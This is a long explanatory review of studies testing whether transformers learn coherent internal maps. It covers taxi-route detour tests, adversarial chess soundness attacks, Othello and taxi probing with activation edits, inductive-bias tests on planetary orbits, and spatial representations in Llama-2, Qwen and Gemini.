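A driver with a good map can find a way around a closed road. Vafa and colleagues tested whether models could do the same, using a version of the detour test that psychologists use on people. As a model generated a route, they replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, always leaving it a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The table gives the share of routes that were valid and reached the destination.

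| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The figure of 0.69 overstates how well the model handles detours. The shortest-paths training routes average about 38 turns. If the test routes were similar, around 68% of them would have had no detour at the 1% rate, so the model apparently recovered from almost none of the detours in the rest.

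The random-walks model did much better, even when the researchers replaced its turns with the legal turn it assigned the lowest probability. It completed 93% of routes with half of its turns replaced, and 51% with three-quarters replaced. It may have learned a better map, or it may have been more used to detours, since random walks are full of pointless turns and shortest paths have none. Both probably contributed, and the detour scores alone can't separate the two effects.

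In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) later trained a standard model on the shortest paths from the same data and got almost the same results. Its compression score was 0.108, and it completed 69% of routes with 1% detours. They then trained a model to predict up to eight turns ahead while keeping its predicted internal states close to those it had on the true route. This raised the compression score only to 0.143 and the completion rate only to 73%.

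Longer training helped more with the random walks. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on that data for six passes because they found that models were still improving after the single pass Vafa and colleagues had used. Their standard model reached 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with random detours at 75% of turns. Some of the incoherence in the original study therefore came from stopping training early. Training the network to also predict its own next internal state raised the scores to 0.71 and 95%.

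The same experiments weaken the link between compression scores and success on detours. Vafa and colleagues had argued that their scores were useful partly because models with better scores also handled detours better. But a model trained with one of Teoh and colleagues' alternative methods scored only 0.32 on compression, half the standard model's score, and still completed 87% of the detour routes. A model trained with another method matched the standard model's 0.64 and completed 95%. A low compression score shows that something is inconsistent, but it is a poor guide to how often routes will fail.

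### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing models of the board game Othello. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. In the detour test, which replaced 10% of moves at random, the championship model completed 5% of its games legally and the synthetic model 97%. The synthetic model's scores show that a transformer can come close to passing these tests.

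The test for large language models was a puzzle about three people in three seats. The model read statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" and judged whether a further statement was still possible. The state is the set of seating arrangements that remain possible. Most of the eight models did well on fully specified puzzles, and GPT-4 solved every puzzle of this kind but scored only 0.21 on compression. The text of the paper puts every model's compression score below 40%, but its table gives 0.53 for the 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5, which still failed for nearly half of the states. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models would do.

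### Chess games that force an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by asking for less. Their test concerns only the move that a model actually makes. If W(s) is the set of legal next moves after history s, and m(s) is the model's move, then the model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal history s after which a legal move exists.

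A sound model never breaks the rules, but it doesn't have to consider every legal move. Testing for soundness suits chess better than using a threshold, because a model trained on strong games should give terrible moves a very low probability, and a threshold can't separate those from illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity add that soundness can be learned in principle, whereas no method is guaranteed to recover a set of rules exactly from legal examples alone, even for finite automata.

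Proving that a chess model is sound would require checking an astronomical number of games, so Balogh and Jelasity search for counterexamples. A program plays white and always makes legal moves. The model plays black, and the program wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The strongest program looks one move ahead. It finds the model's most probable illegal reply to each legal white move, then plays the move for which that probability is highest.

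The researchers trained 24 small transformers on six sets of games. Three sets consisted of random legal moves, and the other three came from real play, with high-quality games from Millionbase, games by the chess engine Stockfish, and human games from the website Lichess. Half the models learned to predict the next move in the usual way, while the rest learned to assign equal probability to every legal move, which teaches the rules more directly. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time.

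Each attack started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the model's training data. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models chose at random among their four most likely options at each step.

| Training games | Usual training, random opponent | Usual training, strongest attack | Trained on all legal moves, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
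| Random, 2 million | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Random, 10 million | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 33% | 79% | 98% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 25% | 65% | 98% |

None of the models was sound. When the models always played their most likely move, the results were similar, except that the Lichess model with the usual training broke the rules in only about 39% of the strongest attacks. Another 24 models with a different architecture, LLaMA, also failed.

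The Lichess result seems to contradict the taxi and Othello studies, where models trained on random data did better. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model looked good because its moves kept leading games towards familiar positions. To test this, they opened games with random legal moves. The strongest attack succeeded 67% of the time after 20 random moves and 86% after 60, so most of the model's apparent soundness depended on starting from a normal position.

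Playing well probably also helped the Lichess model, because winning quickly left it fewer chances to make a mistake. Against a random opponent, its games lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 132 for the model trained on all the legal moves in the same dataset.

This makes the success rates hard to compare. Training on all legal moves often looks worse in the table, but with the 10 million random games it helped the model keep making legal moves for longer against the strongest attack, with games averaging 81 moves instead of 52. Many of these models broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. An illegal move that late counts the same as one just after the opening, though it suggests a problem with long games more than a failure to learn how the pieces move.

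The errors also vary in type. Against the usual model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attack forced an illegal move in 45% of games and a false ending in 50%. Both errors break the rules, but a model that gets checkmate wrong may still represent the position of every piece correctly.

How often a model fails depends heavily on the attack used. Balogh and Jelasity also tried the detour method from the taxi study, in which the opponent always plays the legal move that the model considers least likely. It succeeded in 52% of games against that model, compared with 67% for random moves and 97% for the strongest attack. The taxi models' detour scores may therefore overestimate how well they would perform under a more targeted search. Another attack, designed to cause errors in a probe that read the board from the network, also did poorly. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in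 most of the models, the board state read by the probe has little influence on the moves.

### What the rules can't settle

All of these tests need the true rules. For chess or a street map, a short program can list every legal move. No such program exists for a video of a kitchen, where countless next frames would be acceptable. The tests of Vafa and colleagues also assume a finite number of states, but those of Balogh and Jelasity allow infinitely many, as long as a program can list the legal moves after any history.

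The rules also have to be deterministic for compression and distinction to work as defined. Suppose a door in the courtyard house sometimes jams. A model should give the same probability of getting through after any two histories that end in front of it. A test that only sorts continuations into accepted and rejected would miss the error in a model that put the chance at 90% after one history and 20% after the other, because getting through is possible in both cases. Vafa and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to richer settings but leave that to later work.

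A counterexample has a different weakness. It shows that a street map is unsound, but not whether the map has one wrong link or thousands. An attack's success rate gives some idea of how easy the errors are to reach, though it also depends on the attacker, the openings and the length of the game. It doesn't measure what fraction of the map is wrong. All of these scores come from a model's predictions, so they can't show whether the model has a wrong map or has a good map and is tracking its position on it incorrectly.

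## Looking for the map inside small trained networks

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to tell whether it has a wrong map or a good map with faulty position tracking. They usually study small networks trained on games or street directions, because they know the true state after every move and can check the activations against it.

### Reading the board in Othello

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for this work. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from Othello, in which players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network never saw a board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four possible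 opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. They ran games through the finished network and recorded the 512 numbers that a layer produced after each move. They labelled each recording with the true contents of the board: black, white or empty for every square. For each square, a linear probe multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W and converts the results into three probabilities:

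p = softmax(Wx)

Training adjusts W, but not the network, until the probabilities match the labels. The researchers trained the probe on 80% of the recordings and scored it on the rest. They also tried nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer and can respond to combinations of activations.

The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, while the best nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the difference to the labels "black" and "white". The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the code for a black disc changes every turn. When they changed the labels to "mine" and "yours", linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right.

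### When a probe's score misleads

A powerful probe may compute the answer itself. In the courtyard house, the moves "on, on, back" determine which room the visitor is in. If a network's activations stored only those moves, a large enough probe could learn to calculate the room from them, even though the network had no map.

Li and colleagues guarded against this by training the same probes on a network with random weights. The nonlinear probes got about 26% of squares wrong on that network, so most of their success on the trained network depended on what it had learned.

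Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed another check. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In a control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe could learn only by memorising. They then calculated

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

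A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. The nonlinear probe's high control score suggests it could have memorised much of its answer on the real task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks work, cautions that low selectivity leaves open whether a probe has found the property or something irrelevant.

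Even a selective probe may find information that the network doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared networks whose task required a linguistic property, such as a verb's tense, with networks whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. Information in the input can pass through many layers without affecting the output.

The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a common assumption that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while more complex probes risk finding features it doesn't use. But a linear probe shows only that the information is easy to read, and a causal intervention is needed to show that the network uses it.

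### Editing the board

Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe classified one square as holding a different disc. They repeated the edit in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unedited information. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions. The edits also worked for boards that can't occur in a legal game (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59).

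Nanda and colleagues simplified the edit to one addition per layer:

x′ = x + αp

where p is the probe's direction for, say, "mine" and α sets the strength. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. These results are strong evidence that the network uses the board to choose moves.

The network doesn't seem to rely on its internal board alone, though. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the network also uses shortcuts, since most empty squares are legal moves when the board is nearly full. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses both the board and shortcuts.

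### A street map inside the taxi model

The main reply to the taxi study, published by Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas in September 2026, concerns the large model trained on random walks. Vafa and colleagues had noticed that their models' activations appeared to encode the taxi's location, but they based their conclusions on the models' predictions.

Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection v, giving c_v, and subtracted the average c̄ over all intersections:

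u_v = c_v − c̄

Averaging the activations for an intersection gives a direction in activation space that represents it. To read the taxi's position, the researchers looked for the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18 of 48, this gave the right answer at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The method only compares activations with averages, so it has little capacity to calculate the position on its own.

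They tested whether the network uses this code by "teleporting" the taxi. Suppose intersections X and T are both one move from the goal, but the taxi must go north from X and east from T. When the taxi reached X, the researchers edited the activations h at layer 11:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

If the network uses the code, it should now go east. In a sample of 200 trials, it made the move that was correct from T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with randomly chosen intersections. The edit worked at least once for 99.3% of intersections, which is the paper's headline figure. It worked in more than half of the trials for 94.0% of intersections, which is a stricter and more informative measure.

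A map also needs streets. The intersection codes specified the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections, but knowing that north is legal doesn't tell the network where north leads. Beckmann and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- *Steering:* They inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct one for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3%.
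- *Probing:* They trained a linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict where that move would lead. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

The evidence for streets is good but weaker than the evidence for intersections. Steering, which tests the network's own calculation, missed almost a quarter of streets. Probing did better, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information. As a smaller model trained, its probing score rose from 72.4% to 82.6% while its top-five steering score fell from 59.3% to 32.2%. Beckmann and colleagues argue that steering can miss streets the model has learned, because the test gives the network an artificially short history. That is plausible, but the evidence for streets in that model still comes mainly from probing.

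The network finds its position by updating earlier estimates. When the researchers removed the position codes for all earlier moves in rides of 27 to 34 moves, accuracy at reading the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they removed all but the last six codes, accuracy was 91.7%.

The network chooses between legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a two-dimensional part of its activations whose angle represents the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi travelled that way with the same median error. For goals 18 to 32 moves away, removing the compass cut the arrival rate from 94% to 23%, yet over 99% of moves remained legal. A test that only checks whether moves are legal would therefore miss the loss of the compass.

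### How a good map can produce illegal moves

Vafa and colleagues used random pairs of intersections to draw the model's map. Beckmann and colleagues found that these pairs were typically 32 moves apart, while training rides typically started 9 moves from their goal. The model reached its goal for 81% of pairs and made an illegal move in 8.5% of rides.

They trace the illegal moves to the way the network stores positions. It fits about 4,500 intersections into 1,600 activations, and 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation between the intersections' codes. The codes therefore overlap, which is known as superposition. On average, a signal for one intersection also registers at about 67% strength for the intersection with the most similar code.

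This usually does no harm, because the signal for the true intersection is the strongest. But that signal weakens when the taxi has travelled a long way and is still far from its goal, and background noise grows as the ride gets longer. A wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the network favours moves that are legal there. Situations with at least 60 moves taken and 20 still to go made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test, but accounted for 57.4% of the illegal moves.

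Many of these mix-ups don't lead to an illegal move, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar codes, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call "affordance packing". If the model mistakes one intersection for another and sends the taxi north, that move may still be legal from the taxi's actual position, and the model's memory of recent positions can then correct the error.

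To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the true signal and added noise in rides that had been going well, and this caused illegal moves. In rides that were about to fail, clearing the noise cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. This is good evidence that a corrupted position signal causes most of the errors.

Overlap between codes is a narrower explanation that fits about half of the illegal moves well. In another 29%, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one, and 16% occurred when a separate signal to give up was active. Noise still contributed in these cases, but confusion between similar codes doesn't fully account for them.

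### Does this explain the compression score?

The compression test checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two routes to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed. In all 146, the activations gave the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. So the failures didn't happen because the network placed the taxi at two different intersections when the continuation began.

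They argue that the model instead loses its position later, during the continuation. To test this, they kept the same 60 pairs of routes and moved the goal further away, which made the continuations longer. The compression score fell from 0.983 for the nearest goals to 0.167 for the furthest, and illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Both routes still gave the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases.

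Giving the model its correct position only partly fixes the problem, which suggests that losing track of position is not the only cause. Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's code after every move, both when the model generated continuations and when they scored them. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, closing about a third of the gap to a perfect score, and success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

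This doesn't refute their explanation, because the edit strengthened the correct signal at one layer without clearing the noise. But it leaves most of the gap unexplained. Some of the remaining failures may come from missing streets, and others from errors in predicting when to stop, since the end marker is also scored. The two routes also leave different earlier positions in the network's memory, which continue to affect its predictions, so two histories that give the same current intersection can still lead to different predictions.

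Vafa and colleagues can still claim that the model's predictions are inconsistent, even if the model contains a correct map that it can't use reliably. Someone following its directions would get just as lost as if the model had no map.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the strange map drawn from the model's routes doesn't show the map inside the model. They also found that a high compression score can be misleading, because a model can predict the same wrong continuations for two routes. Early in training, a smaller model scored 0.404 even though only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets.

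Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections in one of the two models trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the other. The original conclusion that these two models lack a coherent street map still looks right.

### Chess probes that seem to have little influence

The chess study found a much weaker connection between a readable board and the next move. Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes on the last layer of their models. They also trained some models to predict the next move and the board together, hoping this would make the models follow the rules more reliably.

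Joint training made little difference against attacks. With 10 million random games, the jointly trained probe read essentially every square correctly on ordinary test games, but the strongest attack still forced an error in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% for the model without joint training.

Balogh and Jelasity then compared the gradient for errors in the board with the gradient for errors in the next move. Each gradient shows how to change the activations to reduce that error. The two were almost perpendicular in every model, whereas they should often point in similar directions if the model used the same information for both.

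The attack designed to make the probe misread the board caused the usual model trained on 10 million random games to make illegal moves. Only 14% of those moves were legal on the board that the probe read. In the other 86%, the activations contained enough information to rule out the move, but the model made it anyway.

This evidence isn't enough to support Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the board read by the probe plays no causal role in most of their models, because they didn't edit the board in the activations and check whether the moves changed. They also looked only at the last layer, where the network may have finished using the board. The successful edits in Othello started in earlier layers, and the taxi edit worked best at layer 11 of 48.

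The perpendicular gradients are also less surprising than they sound, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of these models' layers, are nearly perpendicular too. The results show that an accurate probe on the last layer does not guarantee legal moves, but they don't settle whether the chess models use a representation of the board in earlier layers.

### Testing what a model learns next

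Some of the taxi study's researchers have since proposed a test that doesn't require reading activations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues give a trained model a small new task and examine how it generalises. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of pattern it tends to find in limited data. If a model has learned a map, the patterns it finds should be based on places.

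For the courtyard house, a tester could label each room 0 or 1 at random, for example giving 1 to the north and east rooms and 0 to the others. The tester would train the model further on a few routes, each paired with the label of the room where it ends, then have it predict the labels for new routes. Repeating this with many random labellings shows which routes the model treats alike.

Let m_D(x) be the model's answer for history x after training on a small dataset D, and φ(x) the true state. The two basic measures are

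respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

The first is high if the model gives the same answer for different routes to the same room, and the second is high if it gives different answers for different rooms. They serve much the same purposes as compression and distinction, but they measure how the model learns rather than which continuations it accepts.

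On the published scale, 1 is perfect and 0 means the model is uninformative. A transformer trained on movements along a line of five positions scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing state, although its top prediction was always legal. An Othello transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve either result.

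Vafa and colleagues found that the models tended to group different states with the same legal next moves. When they trained an Othello model to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the board it produced still had the same legal moves as the real one. This resembles affordance packing. Beckmann and colleagues reply that grouping states this way can coexist with a detailed map and can even protect the model from errors. Their taxi model supports this, but they didn't run the inductive-bias test on it.

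The best-known application of the test is to planetary orbits. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). In Newton's theory, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. When the researchers trained copies of the model on 100 small tasks based on this state, the copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

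They then trained it to predict gravitational force, using 1% of the true values for our solar system, and its predictions were poor. After further training on 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that matched its predicted force. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one group of solar systems, the search instead returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It found a different formula for each of five groups, while a comparison model given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

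This test is demanding and may be partly unfair. A planet's own mass directly affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its orbit. Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 times the Earth-Sun distance, which is less than the steps of about 0.014 in which the model recorded positions. The model probably couldn't have worked out most planets' masses from the orbits, whereas the comparison model received them. That could account for some of the strange formulas across solar systems. It's a weaker explanation for the poor results in our own solar system, where the training examples included true forces.

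The result shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge that transfers to new tasks. The orbits themselves could still be perfectly consistent, because a model could produce consistent orbits without representing force, much as Kepler described planetary motion before Newton explained it.

### How training changes the map

Beckmann and colleagues applied their methods to five taxi models. In the table, "intersections read" is the share of intersections they could identify at least 90% of the time, and "teleportation" is the share for which the edit worked in more than half of trials.

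| Training | Intersections read | Teleportation | Streets by probe | Compass error | Detours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small model, next-latent prediction | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

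The choice of training routes mattered by far the most. The models trained on shortest paths had a usable compass but showed little sign of a map, which helps explain why they gave good directions but failed when forced off course. The amount of training can't explain the difference, because the noisy-shortest-paths model processed about 8.4 billion tokens (items of text) and the large random-walks model only 4.7 billion.

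*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast on grids of 16 places. The places had new random names in every sequence, so the networks had to work out each map from the walk they had just read. One network learned to continue random walks. Another read a walk that visited every place once, then had to produce the shortest path between two places.

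The researchers erased the activations for the direction words ("north", "east" and so on) at different layers. When the random-walks network had to complete loops of 4 to 12 steps, erasing these activations in early layers reduced its accuracy to nearly zero, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards had no effect. By layer 8, the network had apparently combined the directions into a position. The shortest-path network continued to depend on the direction words through all 12 layers.

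The random-walks network also performed better on larger grids. It predicted legal steps on grids of 25 places with 98.3% accuracy, while the shortest-path network found only 3.6% of paths from one edge to the opposite edge. These are different tasks, so the gap in scores overstates the difference between the networks' maps.

Baumgartner and colleagues then trained the shortest-path network further, on random walks instead of orderly ones. It now found 78% of the edge-to-edge paths but still relied on the direction words throughout, so it had improved without switching to a self-contained map.

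This experiment can't isolate the effect of the routes, because the researchers graded the random-walks network on every step and the others only on their final path. The taxi models are a cleaner comparison, since the first three all learned only to predict the next item. Together, the studies make a good case that exploration makes networks more likely to learn maps. A random walk visits places from many directions and gives a network no efficient route to copy.

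Changing the training objective helps less. An ordinary transformer can look back at every earlier move, so it doesn't particularly need to summarise them as a current state. Teoh and colleagues added a small second network that must predict the transformer's next internal state from only its current state and the next move. Training the two together pushes the transformer to store everything it needs for future predictions in its current state. They prove that this happens if both networks learn their tasks perfectly.

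In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of the two small models, this method raised the street-probing score from 81.9% to 94.8%, as one would hope from training that rewards predicting where a move leads. Errors about the model's position also fell, from 0.56% of steps to 0.24%. But compression rose only from 0.523 to 0.556, and success on detours hardly changed.

The order in which a map develops suggests why tests of legal moves overstate the quality of these models' maps. Beckmann and colleagues followed a small random-walks model through 300,000 training updates. After 3,000 updates, the researchers could read the full set of legal moves from the model's codes for 98% of intersections, but could reliably identify only 22% of the intersections. The model learned which moves were legal at the taxi's location long before it could distinguish that intersection from others with the same legal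 moves.

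## Spatial maps in large language and vision models

Large language models train on text about real places, and large vision models train on pictures and video of them. Nobody can list every state and legal move behind that data, as a tester can for Othello, so researchers check these models against known facts, such as the latitude of a city, or small scenes with a known layout.

### Reading latitudes from a language model

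The best-known evidence that language models contain a map comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and saved the activations at the end of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested the probes on places not used to train them.

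The probes of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world but only 0.36 for 19,838 places within New York City. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The typical error is roughly √(1 − R²) times the standard deviation of the true positions, or 30% of the standard deviation for the world and 80% for New York. The probes could find the right part of the world, but within the city they did only a little better than always guessing the average position.

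The probe may also supply some of the geography. If the activations indicated only which country a place is in, a probe could learn the centre of each country and still score well. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model encodes spatial features and the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

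Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that a model's answers about space agree with one another. Suppose a model answers, in three separate conversations, that town A is north of town B, B is north of C, and C is north of A. No three latitudes fit those answers, but a probe would still produce a consistent set because it gives each town a single latitude. As with the campus maps that students drew from memory, a tester can find the contradiction only by asking for each judgement separately.

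Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade that the smallest Llama-2 model predicted for a song, a film and a book by setting the activation of one neuron to different values. This suggests that the model uses its signal for dates, but it isn't evidence that the model's answers about places would fit on one map.

### Links that a model combines when asked

If a language model put everything in one coordinate system, many of its answers would agree automatically, because it would derive them all from the same positions. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, build such a system from relationships stated in a prompt. Each prompt contained two relationships among three people or things and a question about a relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters usually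 answered correctly, even when the names were random strings of three letters.

The researchers then ran what they call mosaic experiments. They recorded a model's activations on two prompts, spliced part of one recording into the other, and asked the model a question about the result. In the most important experiment, the first prompt said that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol, which makes Carol Alice's granddaughter. The second prompt said that Alice has a *mother*, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. The researchers replaced the activations for the first prompt's last words, "has daughter Carol", with those from the second. These words are the same in both prompts, so the activations can differ only because of what came before.

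If the model had worked out Carol's position in the family as it read, the new activations would contain the position "Alice's sister", and the model would answer "sister". If it had stored only the link between Beth and Carol, it would combine that link with the first prompt's link between Alice and Beth and answer "granddaughter". The models mostly behaved as if they had stored separate links. In some cases, mainly with family trees, the answers shifted towards "sister" and sometimes closely matched it, so models also seem to work out some positions in advance.

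This format resembles the cognitive graph that people seem to use in wormhole mazes, so the links around a loop may not fit together. Qin and colleagues didn't test loops, though. Their prompts describe chains of two links, which can't contradict themselves. In the courtyard house, a contradiction could appear only at the fourth door.

Most of the 14 tasks weren't spatial either. They covered family trees, groups of equivalent items, orderings such as by age, and biological and other networks in which one thing helps or hinders another. Models may well store street directions in the same way, but this experiment doesn't show that they do.

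The researchers also created a contradiction on purpose. They told a model that Alice has a daughter called Beth, then edited some of the stored information that the model retrieves when it answers. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but it gave Beth's mother as "Daisy", a name from another prompt. No single family tree fits both answers. The edit worked because the model uses separate stored information for each direction of a relationship, so one can change without the other. The experiment doesn't show how often unedited models contradict themselves.

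All the models had to answer immediately. Qin and colleagues suggest that a model that writes out its reasoning first could revise its map in the process. Their results may therefore not apply to current reasoning models answering a difficult question about a layout.

### Positions and headings in text puzzles

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses three explicitly spatial tasks. In the first, a model reads statements such as "A is left of B" and works out the relative position of two objects that no statement links directly. In the second, it follows a series of turns and gives the final heading. In the third, it applies moves, rotations and other operations to a point and gives the final coordinates. The table shows the English results for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, with the best probe score from any layer.

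| Task | Qwen: correct answers | Qwen: probe R² | Llama: correct answers | Llama: probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative positions | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Heading after turns | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Coordinates after moves | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The paper reports an R² of about 0.25 for Qwen's coordinates in one passage, but 0.40 in the results table and a later passage. Even at 0.40, the typical error is about 77% of the standard deviation. By comparison, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) reports R² values of 0.81 and 0.85 for reading the ball's horizontal position from two small world models of the Atari game Breakout.

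Probes recovered about as much information from Llama's activations as from Qwen's, but Llama, unlike Qwen, almost never answered correctly. It scored far below chance on the multiple-choice questions, so it probably failed to answer in the required format.

Position was easiest to read in the middle layers, and the signal faded sharply towards the end of the network. An and colleagues interpret the fading as a sign that the model fails to carry spatial information through to its answer. But the last layers need to hold only the chosen option, so some fading is expected even in a model that uses a good map.

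The interventions are better evidence. When An and colleagues replaced Qwen's middle-layer activations with ones for a different position, its answers shifted towards that position, so the model does use the position signal, although the signal is weak. The effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers.

A sparse autoencoder separates activations into individual features. Using one to find and remove the most important spatial features cut accuracy by 14.5% on the coordinate task and 29% on the heading task. The heading result is hard to interpret because Qwen was close to chance on that task and the probes didn't detect a heading.

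Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features overlapped between tasks. An and colleagues conclude that the models have fragmented representations instead of one shared map. That is plausible for models of this size, but the tasks also require different calculations. For example, many errors on the coordinate task were arithmetic mistakes, which a shared map wouldn't prevent.

*SpatialText* (2026), which tests language models with spatial questions in plain text, reports a similar unevenness in their behaviour. They do well with compass directions and global coordinates but poorly with directions relative to an observer, such as left and right. For example, a model may correctly identify which room is north of another but not which one is on a visitor's left.

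### Asking a model to draw the room

Researchers can also ask a model to draw its map. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives language models a written record of a walk and asks them to turn it into a grid or a list of connected places. The best-known test of this kind for models that take visual input is VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues presented in *Thinking in Space* (2024). It has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces.

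Yang and colleagues showed the videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model they tested, and asked it to place the objects on a 10 × 10 grid. For each pair of objects, they counted the distance on the model's grid as correct if it was within one square of the distance on the true grid. The model got 64% of distances right for neighbouring objects, but its accuracy fell steeply for objects further apart. They concluded that the model forms a series of local maps rather than a single global one.

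A single map with the wrong scale could produce the same pattern. The test allows an error of one square at every distance, so it is stricter for distant pairs in relative terms. If a model draws an otherwise perfect map 20% too small, two objects that should be 2 squares apart end up 1.6 apart, which counts as correct, but two that should be 8 apart end up 6.4 apart, which counts as wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model gets the overall layout wrong, but not that it has several maps that disagree.

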